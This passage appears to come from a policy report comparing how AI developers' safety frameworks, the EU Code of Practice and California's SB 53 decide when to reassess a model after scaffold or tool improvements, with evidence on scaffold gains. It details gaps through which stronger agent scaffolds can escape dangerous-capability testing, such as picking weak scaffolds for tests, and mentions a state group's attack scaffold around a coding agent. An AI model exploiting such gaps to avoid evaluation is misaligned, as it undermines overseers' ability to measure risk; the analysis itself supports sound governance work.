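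The improvement was plainly material. The score on a test of abstract reasoning puzzles rose from 31.1% to 77.1%, and the score on a set of long professional tasks rose from 18.4% to 33.5%. But three months had also passed, so the 2024 schedule would have called for tests at about the same time. The card describes a mixture of the two approaches, with tests "at a fixed cadence and when a significant capability jump is detected", but doesn't give the length of the interval.

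According to the card, if a model stays below an alert threshold, the company can assume that models developed before the next regular tests will not reach the CCL. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below the alert thresholds for weapons, manipulation, AI research and misalignment. It stayed below the AI research threshold even though its average score on a set of research engineering tasks rose from 1.04 to 1.27 on a scale adjusted for human performance. On one task it cut the running time of a fine-tuning script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution ran in 94.

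Cyberattacks were different, because Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable still, so Google DeepMind tested it further and concluded that it remained below the CCL. Once a model is past an alert threshold, the buffer no longer supports the assumption about later models, and the developer needs direct evidence of how far they are from the CCL. A new hacking scaffold for Gemini 3.1 Pro would therefore have added to the abilities of a model already between the alert threshold and the CCL.

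The testers also ran the hacking tests with and without Deep Think, a mode that uses more computing to answer. The model did considerably worse with Deep Think after accounting for the extra computing, and even with a lot of computing, the results did not suggest greater ability. This comparison of two ways of running a released model is close to what one would want for a new scaffold, and it shows that an intended enhancement may not help at a dangerous task.

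The card also contains a little evidence of how much the harness, the software around a model, can matter. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of coding in a terminal, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 56.9% in the same harness, a gain of 11.6 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% in that harness and 77.3% in OpenAI's own, a difference of 12.6 points. Settings other than the harness may have differed, and one coding test is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. Still, changing the harness can apparently raise a score on this test about as much as the update for which Google DeepMind ran a full evaluation.

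Gemini 4 Argon, from October 2026, has its own report of more than 90 pages, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It assesses the model against the CCLs for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and against the tracked levels for weapons and loss of control. It has separate sections on elicitation and on tests by outside organizations. For AI research, Google DeepMind looked at how its own work was changing as well as at the model, and found no significant end-to-end acceleration. Evidence from its own work automatically includes the effects of the scaffolds its researchers use.

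Many smaller releases came between these large ones. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists thirteen other Gemini cards between those for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and Argon in October. Four are for successive general-purpose Flash models, 3.5 to 3.8, dated from May 19 to September 2, and the last two are 20 days apart. Laboratory studies and long expert probing would be hard to repeat at that pace, so whether a model gets them depends heavily on a quick check for material gains.

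### What Google DeepMind gained and lost by dropping the numbers

A fixed multiple requires a developer to test before it knows whether anything important has changed, which wastes effort when a larger model is no more dangerous. It also doesn't trigger a test when only the scaffold improves. The three-month condition narrowed that gap if it meant calendar time. Outsiders could also have checked the dates if Google DeepMind had published them.

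The materiality test focuses assessment on models whose capabilities have risen, and it can require an assessment when a better model is released instead of months later. But like any trigger based on a judged gain, it is circular, because deciding whether an assessment is needed already requires some judgment of how much capability has risen. Google DeepMind also decides for itself what is material. The company's threshold for AI research has similarly moved from a number to a qualitative description. In 2024 the example was a model that could make algorithms improve three times as fast, while version 3.1 refers to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

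For scaffolds, the most important loss is the time limit. If the 2024 rule meant three calendar months, a scaffold finished the day after an assessment would have gone unassessed for about that long. Under version 3.1, it could go unassessed indefinitely unless Google DeepMind releases a new version of the model or decides to reassess the current one. Frequent releases make a long gap less likely for the newest models, and the "fixed cadence" on the Gemini 3.1 Pro card may already prevent one. If Google DeepMind specified the interval between assessments in the framework, it could keep the materiality test and still limit how long a better scaffold goes unassessed.

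## Triggers at Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Naver, Magic and other developers

Google DeepMind dropped fixed numbers, but some other developers still use calendar deadlines or test scores to decide when to assess a model. METR's December 2025 comparison covers nine frameworks besides those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It lists six of them, from Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon, as setting rules for the timing or frequency of evaluations. METR also lists Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon, but not Magic or Naver, as intending to elicit a model's full capabilities.

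METR lists no rule for when Cohere, NVIDIA or xAI should assess their models, though xAI has since adopted one. Cohere runs final tests before releasing a product to customers, and notes that customers may want to test the systems they build on its models. NVIDIA's risk categories depend partly on a model's level of autonomy, so an agent scaffold could move a product into a higher category.

### Calendar rules at Microsoft and Naver

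Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) divides testing into a quick screen and a deeper assessment. The screen consists of benchmarks for general abilities such as scientific reasoning, tool use and software engineering. Microsoft runs it during and after pretraining, after post-training and before deployment. It then repeats the screen at least every six months to measure how much fine-tuning, tools and other post-training enhancements have improved the model. A model that shows frontier capabilities gets the deeper assessment, which tests directly for dangerous abilities.

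If Microsoft tested a model in January and its engineers wrote a much better control loop in April, the next screen would be due by July. Better tools are one of the stated reasons for the deadline, so it clearly applies even if the model's weights haven't changed. Microsoft requires only this screen after six months, whereas Anthropic's 2024 rule required a comprehensive assessment.

The screen will also miss the gain unless testers run it with the new loop. Microsoft's framework calls for "concerted efforts" at elicitation in the deeper assessment but sets no such standard for the screen. Those efforts may include using several agents together, optimizing the prompts, or connecting the model to whichever tools and plugins help it most.

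It is also unclear what happens if the screen shows a gain in a model that has already had a deeper assessment. Microsoft repeats the deeper assessment if there are "material changes to the deployed model's risk profile", and both of its examples involve fine-tuning. A loop that doubles a model's success at hacking should count as a material change, but Microsoft would have to decide that it does.

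Microsoft also screens any model, its own or another company's, that it fine-tunes with more than a third of the compute used to train the base model. If it doesn't know how much compute another company's base model used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A new scaffold can't set off this trigger, and by Davidson and colleagues' estimate, a typical fine-tuning enhancement uses far too little compute to do so.

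Naver, a South Korean internet company, once had a stricter schedule. Naver (2024) aimed to evaluate its most capable AI systems every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. Google DeepMind used the same multiple at the time. At a steady rate of growth, Naver's sixfold condition would almost never have applied first, because performance would have had to grow by

6⁴ = 1,296x a year

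to increase sixfold in three months. The condition was useful mainly for sudden jumps, such as the arrival of a much larger model.

At Naver, a sudden jump in performance from better scaffolding probably would not have counted as a trigger for a new assessment. According to a footnote in Naver's table of evaluation cycles, performance can be estimated from the computing used to train the system, which new scaffolding doesn't change. The evaluation due at least every three months would still have covered the scaffolding if testers used it, but that schedule applied only to the risk of losing control of AI. Naver handled misuse, including biochemical weapons, through a separate matrix with no fixed interval.

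Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published on July 7, contains neither number. Naver now assesses services, each of which may combine several models, because the same model can pose different risks in different products. For a high-impact service in a sensitive field, it conducts an impact assessment before launch and continues safety evaluations afterward. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company had already applied its new review process, from design to launch, to AI Tab, a service it released in June.

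A service includes its scaffold, and Naver gives its AI Shopping Agent as an example of how risks change when AI acts for users. A new agent service would therefore get a review even if it ran on an old model. But the review covers whether the service works as intended and whether its outputs are harmful or inaccurate. The new framework doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so a scaffold that made a shopping agent much better at hacking could pass the review without anyone measuring that ability.

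### Benchmark scores at Magic and G42

In the policy METR quotes, Magic, which develops AI coding models, sets its trigger at 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a public test made up of programming contest problems. If a model exceeds that score at the end of a training run, Magic will add a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations to its policy before substantial further development or public release. If those evaluations aren't ready by then, it will halt development until they are.

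METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the best, works similarly. The developer relies on low-cost evaluations while its models are below a "General Capability Threshold" and begins more thorough ones once they reach it. This is a sensible way to save effort, since a model with weak general abilities is unlikely to be the first to help someone build a weapon.

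A benchmark score can count gains from scaffolding automatically, which training compute cannot. Suppose a model solves 30% of the problems when it gives a single answer. Engineers then add a loop that runs each program against some tests and lets the model try once more if the program fails. If the two attempts are independent and the tests catch every error, the new score is

1 − (1 − 0.3)² = 0.51.

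The model has passed Magic's threshold without any change to its weights. The real gain would be smaller, because a model that fails a hard problem once is likely to fail it again.

This works only if someone reruns the benchmark with the loop. Magic's trigger refers to the score at the end of a training run, and engineers may write the loop months later. The policy also requires a member of staff to report to the board every quarter on the current proficiency of Magic's AI systems on its public and private benchmarks, which could close this gap. A better loop would show up in the scores within about three months, provided staff rerun the tests with the latest software for each report instead of copying the score from the last training run.

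The choice of scaffold also gives the company some control over the result. A developer has a commercial reason to advertise its best score, obtained with a strong scaffold, and a reason to use a weaker scaffold when a high score would bring extra work. Magic could prevent this by promising to use the highest score it has obtained or published with any scaffold. Because the benchmark is public, outsiders with access to the model can also run it, including with scaffolds that Magic didn't write.

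A single threshold is also limited because a model can cross it only once. After Magic's models pass 50%, the threshold can't trigger another test, even if the score rises to 90%. From then on, Magic's policy requires it to test for dangerous capabilities before publicly deploying any model that exceeds the current frontier of coding performance. But that frontier rises as other companies improve, so a new scaffold could make Magic's model much more capable without taking it past the frontier.

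Improvements are harder to see as a model's benchmark score approaches 100%. A scaffold that halves a model's failures would raise a score of 40% to 70%, but a score of 95% only to 97.5%. A rule that requires a new assessment after a gain of, say, 10 points would be triggered by the first improvement but not the second.

Microsoft tries to avoid this by screening only with benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. It also requires enough prompts to allow for randomness in the model's answers. The number of prompts matters near a fixed threshold. On a test of 100 independent problems, a score of 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so a model at 48% may be no weaker than one at 52%. When a saturated benchmark is replaced, new scores aren't comparable with old ones. To find out what a scaffold has added since January, testers have to run January's setup on the new benchmark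 too.

A coding score is also only indirect evidence of danger, and is more informative about cyberattacks and automated AI research than about biological weapons, though Magic's policy covers all three. Microsoft considers general benchmarks the most useful early warning available, but plans to screen more with direct tests of dangerous abilities as those tests mature.

According to METR, the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 presumes that its model is below a capability threshold if it scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than an outside model found to be "definitively below" that threshold. If this preliminary check can't rule out a dangerous capability, G42 runs in-depth evaluations.

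This lets a developer benefit from testing that others have done, but any weakness in that testing carries over. If the outside model's developer tested it in January with a poor scaffold, the finding that it was safe may no longer hold in April, in which case the presumption about G42's model wouldn't hold either. The comparison is fair only if both models run in equally good scaffolds. G42 lists agentic tool use among its elicitation techniques, so tools affect how it runs a test, but a new tool doesn't by itself require a new test.

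### Updated models at Amazon, xAI and Meta

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework commits the company to retesting models already on the market before "any major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". The word "could" means that Amazon must test when a gain is possible, without waiting for proof of one. Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission repeats the rule for updates that could "materially enhance model capabilities".

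Neither version settles whether a new control loop is an update to the model. "Underlying capabilities" suggests the abilities of the model itself, and the framework's main text doesn't mention scaffolds or agents. Amazon does promise "maximal capability evaluations" to find the limits of what a model can do, and these could reasonably include a strong scaffold. The framework sets no maximum interval between tests, so a scaffold that Amazon doesn't regard as a major update might never lead to a new test.

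Amazon's published results show that a model's place in the product range is a poor guide to its ability. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Nova 2.0 Lite scored 0.49 on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, compared with 0.48 for Nova Premier and 0.34 for Nova 1.0 Pro. On a harder virology test, Nova 2.0 Lite scored 0.29 and Nova 1.0 Pro scored 0.15. Amazon tested Nova 2.0 Lite as a new model, so the results don't show how the company treats updates to an existing one.

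xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force from June 30, requires a full risk assessment at least once a year. On Anthropic's informal estimate of post-training gains, a model could improve by the equivalent of three times its training compute between assessments. Between full assessments, xAI "may" run smaller evaluations, for example when it releases an updated model or when new integrations into its systems materially increase risk. A new agent loop could be such an integration, but xAI doesn't commit to testing it.

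xAI is unusually direct about what scaffolds can do. It writes that frontier models in "agentic harnesses" can already give attackers meaningful help with finding targets, developing exploits and running campaigns. It therefore benchmarks its models in agentic cybersecurity settings, but its only firm deadline is the annual one.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has the most explicit scaffolding trigger of any developer discussed here. Meta dates this second version to April 8, 2026, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta will publish a new preparedness report, with a risk assessment and test results, when it releases an existing model with significant changes that materially increase capabilities in the risk areas it tracks. Its examples include code execution tools, automation of in-depth research and "agent scaffolding".

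This differs from Meta's earlier framework, which, in the passages METR quotes, mentioned scaffolding only as something testers should account for. Testers still account for it, and Meta evaluates the model as part of a system with the tools and scaffolding available for the planned deployment. Meta also recognizes that a model could reach the critical risk level while engineers are building a scaffold around it, so risk can rise during development after training has finished.

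Meta applies a similar rule to trials that give a new version to a limited share of users. If the version is reasonably likely to be more capable than earlier ones in a catastrophic risk area, Meta will do a preliminary assessment before the trial begins. An April control loop could therefore need testing before any customer used it.

The main limit is the word "materially". Meta presumes that a model with a "non-material" new scaffold or tool has the same risk level as before, and requires no new report. That is reasonable for small changes, but Meta doesn't specify how large a gain must be to count as material, or whether several small gains can count together. For retraining, by contrast, it compares the total computing used with that of the last version covered by a published report. If it also measured scaffolding gains against the last report, a series of small improvements would eventually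 require a new report.

A third party's scaffold doesn't meet Meta's release trigger, because Meta hasn't released anything new. Meta also promises to update a report promptly when a change in circumstances materially alters its risk assessment, and a powerful public scaffold could be such a change. But if Meta has already published the model's weights, the update would only inform people about the risk.

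| Developer | What calls for a test or a new assessment | Scaffolds, tools or agents named? | Date of document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Screen every six months; deeper test after material changes in risk | Yes, as a reason for the screen and in how the deeper test is run | February 2026 |
| Naver, old rule | Three months, or sixfold performance | No | August 2024 |
| Naver, current rule | Launch of a high-impact service in a sensitive field | Agents, as services | July 2026 |
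| Magic | More than 50% on LiveCodeBench | Not in the trigger | By March 2025 |
| G42 | Benchmark scores that can't rule out a dangerous ability | Only in how tests are run | By March 2025 |
| Amazon | Major update that could enhance capabilities | No | By March 2025 |
| Meta | Release with a material gain in capability | Yes, in the trigger and in how tests are run | April 2026 |
| xAI | One year; optional tests after updates or riskier integrations | Harnesses, as a cyber risk | June 2026 |
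| NVIDIA | No timing rule | Level of autonomy, in the risk category | By March 2025 |

Careful readers can find it hard to tell whether a framework has a timing rule. In its March 2025 edition, METR counted xAI as having one and Meta as having none, but by December it had reversed both judgments. xAI had replaced its draft in the meantime. For Meta, METR cited a rule for testing an early checkpoint and testing further if the results were strong enough. That rule helps determine how thoroughly Meta tests a model during development, but it doesn't require Meta to reassess the model after release.

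## Triggers in the EU Code of Practice and California law

Company safety frameworks began as voluntary policies that a developer could change or break without legal consequences. Two laws now give them some legal force. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are risks of large-scale harm specific to such models, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European text covers scaffolds much more than SB 53 does.

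### Who has to comply, and since when

The European Commission published its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on July 10, 2025. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and the AI Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The independent experts who led the drafting wrote in an accompanying statement, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, that they had assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

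The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not enforce them by demanding information, requiring access to models or ordering recalls until a year later. Models already on the market when the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

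The Code is voluntary, and a company may comply with the Act in some other way. Signing does not prove compliance, but the Commission may reduce a fine because a company has signed. Bristows, a law firm, notes that companies that don't sign must expect to report their own measures, explain how these differ from the Code's, and perhaps answer more requests for information and access.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Any later fine-tuning counts toward the total. Only those developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and comply with it.

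### Lighter tests and full assessments

The Code has two levels of testing. Developers run the lighter tests, which can be fully automated, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life, including after release. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, compute used when the model runs, or "affordances", which include the model's access to tools and other AI models.

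Each developer chooses its own trigger points but must describe and justify them in its framework. The Code's list only gives examples, so a developer could in principle rely on training compute alone. That choice would be hard to justify, because the Code elsewhere lists access to tools as a source of systemic risk.

In a full assessment, the developer identifies the model's systemic risks, analyzes each one with rigorous tests, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must do this before it first puts a model on the market, and again whenever the Code requires it to update its Model Report. The developer sends this report, which contains the results and its reasons for going ahead, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

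### When a better scaffold requires a new assessment

A developer must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". The European Commission text gives five examples of such grounds:

- A condition has come about that the developer had listed in advance as one that would invalidate its justification.
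- What the model can do, tends to do or has access to changes materially, for instance through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute".
- People use the model, or build it into AI systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- Something else suggests that the earlier assessment was materially wrong, such as a much better method of testing.

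The second example treats added tools and extra compute the same as further training. This covers scaffolding more directly than most company policies do. Among the developers discussed so far, only Meta names agent scaffolding in its trigger. The word "scaffold" doesn't appear in the Code's list, but a loop that gives a model a terminal and lets it work for twenty rounds adds both tools and inference compute. A scaffold that only improves the prompt fits less obviously, but it would still count if it materially changed the model's capabilities, because the list is not exhaustive.

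The glossary also defines a model with access to different tools as another version of the same model, so a new version doesn't need new weights. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework is unclear on this point.

The word "materially" applies to the developer's justification as well as to the change, so the result depends on how much room the last assessment left. Suppose a developer sets a risk tier (the Code's term for a capability threshold) at solving 50% of a set of hacking exercises, and keeps a safety margin of 15 percentage points. It can then accept the risk only up to

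50% − 15% = 35%.

In January the model solves 20%. If a new control loop doubles this to 40% in April, the justification fails even though the model is still below the tier. If the loop raises the score only to 24%, the January report can stand. Several small gains can also add up to a breach, because each new score is compared with the same limit.

Real justifications may not be this exact. The Code requires measurable tiers and a safety margin that allows for later capability gains and for tests that didn't draw out the model's full capabilities. It doesn't set the size of the margin, but developers must give details of it in the Model Report, so the AI Office can see what allowance a company made for better scaffolds.

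"Reasonable grounds" is also a firmer standard than a company's own judgment. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for internal models, for example, starts only when Anthropic makes its own determination. Under the Code, the AI Office could argue that a company had good reason to reassess a model and failed to do so, even if the company never concluded that it did.

### Deadlines for the developer's own changes

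If a developer deliberately changes a model and sells the result, and the change undermines its justification, the developer must finish the full assessment before the change reaches the market. A company selling the April loop as a coding agent would therefore have to test it first.

For any other change, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the grounds for an update. This looser deadline seems to apply to a scaffold that only the developer's own staff use, since nothing new reaches the market. The Code covers a developer's own use of its models, so a powerful internal scaffold can require a new assessment, but there is no fixed deadline for it.

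Testing before launch could be burdensome, because the Code suggests that at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. A company that updates its agents every week can't spend four weeks testing each update, so it has a strong reason to conclude that most updates are immaterial. Developers can reduce the work by reusing any part of the earlier assessment that still holds. For example, if a loop improves a model's hacking but not its usefulness in biology, the biological tests may not need repeating.

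They can also reduce it by testing well the first time. At a minimum, testers must match what a realistic attacker could get out of the model, and they must use scaffolding and tools equivalent to those in the model's expected use. Expected use includes products the company is planning or merely considering. It also includes products others have built on similar models, if the company knows of them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model. So if engineers were already considering the April loop in January, the January test should have included something equivalent.

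Model Reports must also describe the techniques the developer intends to use to develop the model over the next six months, and how later versions may differ in capability. This is a rough forecast of g(T), though the Code requires only a high-level description.

### The six-month update and its exceptions

Even if nothing seems to have undermined the justification, developers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months and complete a full assessment for each update. They can skip an update only if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed, if they will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one they have already assessed.

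Read literally, the first exception excludes any model that has gained a new tool, however small the benefit, because the tool gives the model new affordances. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is looser because it exempts changes that are not material.

The third exception matters more in practice. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it needs to do little more for them. To qualify, a smaller model must score no higher than the larger one on light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and have no known difference in tools or other affordances that could materially raise the risk. If the company later gave Haiku a powerful agent loop that it had never tested with Opus, the exception might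 no longer apply.

A new scaffold can also undermine the comparison by casting doubt on the assessment of Opus, in which case Opus may stop being a valid reference. The company then has six months to find another reference model or start treating Haiku as fully subject to the Code. That is a long time to allow, because the same scaffold might work with Haiku from the first day.

### METR's worked example

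METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a company might write to meet these requirements. It is a template for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53. METR does not present it as a recommendation and does not believe that following it would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

The imaginary developer runs lighter tests at these points:

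- at each doubling of effective compute
- after each phase of post-training
- before it gives more teams access to the model
- before it gives the model new tools or other abilities
- before it uses the model to run significant internal operations
- when the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks

A developer following the EU Code of Practice carries out a full assessment before releasing a model. It repeats the assessment whenever the model's capabilities or affordances, or the assumptions behind its risk decision, have changed or will change materially. It also does so every six months for its most capable models. The Code allows some exceptions.

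Suppose this developer writes the April loop, which gives the model a terminal for the first time. The new tool triggers a lighter test before the model gets it, so testers run a set of hacking exercises with the loop. They find that the success rate has doubled. If that is a material change, a full assessment follows. This mostly solves the circularity of a trigger that depends on a judged gain in capability, because the first test takes little effort and an easily recognized event triggers it. A loop that uses the same tools more cleverly could still go untested, unless someone regards it as a new ability or notices better benchmark scores.

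METR's template says the developer runs the lighter tests "during development", which may include work done after a model goes on sale. The template quotes Commission guidelines under which any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. This arguably includes a loop that the company's own engineers write after launch. It excludes loops written by customers, because they aren't working on the provider's behalf.

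The template also leaves a blank where the company must justify its trigger points. This is probably the hardest part to write, because the company would have to explain why, for example, doubling compute calls for a test but increasing it by 50% doesn't.

### Substantial modifications in California

California's law focuses more on disclosure than on testing. A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A large developer's report must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments the developer carried out under its own framework, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

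California law requires each large developer to describe in its framework how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The Legislature did not define a substantial modification, so each developer writes its own trigger, which the state requires it to publish and follow.

It is unclear whether adding a scaffold modifies a model in this sense. The statute defines deployment as making a model available for uses that include "combination with other software", which suggests that a scaffold is separate from the model and leaves it unmodified. But the law defines an AI model broadly as an "engineered or machine-based system", and a model together with its scaffold could fit that description. The definition of catastrophic risk also covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model contributed materially. A developer that ignored scaffolds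 would therefore leave out a danger that the law covers, though it might not break the rule on modified versions.

On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic supported updating a model's published documentation after a substantial modification and argued that transparency standards should be flexible and lightweight. A flexible standard makes sense while testing methods are changing quickly, but it lets companies define "substantial" very differently.

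If each company used the trigger in its main safety framework to decide when California's law requires a transparency report, Meta would probably have to publish one for a scaffolding loop that doubled a model's success at hacking. Google DeepMind and Anthropic might not have to, because their triggers focus on new checkpoints or new models.

The law doesn't directly require a new test, even when a modification is substantial. The report has to summarize assessments made under the developer's framework, so if the framework didn't call for a new one, there may be little to add. An analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly describes the duty as explaining "whether and how" a developer assesses catastrophic risk, with no particular standard for the explanation.

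The main contribution of California's law may be that it makes a company's own promises enforceable. If a large developer's framework promises a new test every six months and the company skips one, the state's attorney general can sue. A promise to retest after "material" changes is much harder to enforce, because the company can argue that a change wasn't material. The law therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep dates and numbers out of frameworks, even though outsiders can check those parts most easily. A company can also drop a trigger if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

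A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment of models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The state could therefore learn of a powerful internal scaffold fairly soon, but only if the developer has assessed it. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

### Scaffolds that outsiders write

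Neither the Code nor SB 53 puts these duties on a company that only builds scaffolds around someone else's model. The Code's safety chapter applies to providers of models, not of AI systems, and SB 53 applies to those who train frontier models. If a startup builds a scaffold that makes a model far more dangerous, the model's developer is still responsible for assessing the result, but may not know that the scaffold exists.

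This gap could become more important. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that a developer can't foresee every way others will extend its model. Finding the best scaffold takes experimentation, but once someone has found it, the method spreads freely, unlike a proprietary model. The paper cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for an attack in the fall of 2025.

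They suggest that developers watch public leaderboards for agents, along with code repositories, research papers and social media, and reassess released models when a new technique appears. The Code already requires a developer to gather information about what its model can do after release, and the suggested methods include public leaderboards and monitoring of software repositories and forums. The developer must consider these methods but doesn't have to use all of them. If it finds a public scaffold that makes its January tests look too weak, the fifth ground for an update applies, even though the developer has changed nothing. That goes further than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which has no definite trigger for a customer's scaffold.

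Outside evaluators may find a better scaffold before the developer does. Unless a model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, the Code requires its developer to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. These evaluators can try new scaffolds, and the developer normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days. Private scaffolds are much harder to find, because an attacker has no reason to publish one that works well for hacking. The developer might learn of it only after it has caused damage.

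Goemans and colleagues also propose giving some responsibility to the companies that build unusually capable systems on other firms' models, since they know best what their software adds. However, it is hard to pick out those few systems from a very large number of ordinary products. One could object that regulating the model's developer is enough, because the model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. The researchers accept that many prominent demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, but reply that more people can reach dangerous capabilities as the models available to everyone improve, even if the most capable systems still depend on frontier models.

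### Enforcement

The Commission's enforcement powers date only from August 2026. To use them in a dispute over a scaffold, the AI Office would need to know that the scaffold existed and that it changed the model's risks. In their July 2025 statement, the experts who led the drafting praised the office's staff but wrote that nobody there was assigned to track developments at the frontier. They called for a foresight unit and for the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Without that capacity, the office depends largely on what developers report. The public sees even less, because companies only have to publish summaries of their Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

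In California, only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. For a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold for large companies, one maximum penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Such a company may worry more about a public lawsuit than about the fine.

Employees may be the state's best source of information. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report their employer to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe it has violated the law. They could well know that their company began selling a new agent without a test its framework required. From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report on these disclosures, but only in anonymized and aggregated form.

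## Experiments on how much a better scaffold adds to the same model

A rule about scaffolds matters only if a better scaffold can substantially improve a model between assessments. Researchers have measured such gains by keeping a model's weights fixed and changing the software around it, or how much computing it may use on a task. Their results range from no detectable difference to a tripled score, and much of this variation depends on how good the original scaffold was.

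### Compute-equivalent gain

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues tried to put very different enhancements on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain. In principle, one calculates it in four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained efficiently with compute C.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new score p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
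4. Divide C′ by C.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" measures the gain from an enhancement as the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve performance as much. It estimates gains from published results rather than new experiments, usually by finding a small model that beat a larger one thanks to an enhancement. The ratio of the two models' training compute is then a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement even though one of its tools was a translator, so the gain there was about 1.

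Most of the enhancements gave gains above 5, and many gave gains above 20. The gains from prompting varied as much as those from tool use. Giving a model a few solved examples produced a gain of more than 26 on one group of language tests but only about 2 on others. Asking it to reason step by step produced a gain of about 9 on many tests, though the researchers found smaller gains when they repeated the estimate with newer models.

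They could estimate very little for scaffolds. Their main figure concerns LATS, a scaffold that explores a tree of possible next steps and learns from failed attempts. On short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 10. The cost was high, because LATS considered five options at each of up to eight levels and called the model twice for each:

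5 × 8 × 2 = 80 times the computing per problem.

When no suitable pair of models existed, the researchers sometimes assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds b points to a score, an enhancement that adds Δ points has a gain of

10^(Δ/b).

On a question-answering test, LATS scored 39 points higher than a simpler agent, and GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5. The formula gives 10^(39/15), or about 400. But b is based on only two models here, and if it were 20, the result would fall to about 90. The formula also gives very high values when extra training barely improves a score, because b is then close to zero, so a very high value may be due to the test and not to an especially powerful scaffold.

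Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure but thought the figures together showed the typical size of the benefit. The figures are for models from 2020 to 2023, most of which could do little as agents. Later studies mostly report scores without converting them into compute.

### The same model in different coding scaffolds

Many of these studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from twelve Python projects. An agent gets the code and a description of the bug, and hidden tests check its repair. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) estimates that a good scaffold can raise the score by up to 20%. In one example from the paper, Claude 3.7 solved 62.3% of the problems without a custom scaffold and 70.2% with one.

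The largest gap Brand and Denain reported was for DeepSeek R1-0528, an open Chinese model. It scored 33% with the tools they used at the research group Epoch AI, whereas DeepSeek reported 57.6% with another scaffold. Two organizations ran the tests, so this was not a controlled comparison. Brand and Denain also found that some models often failed to call the tools correctly, which ended the attempt, so part of such a gap may come from a poor match between a model and its tools.

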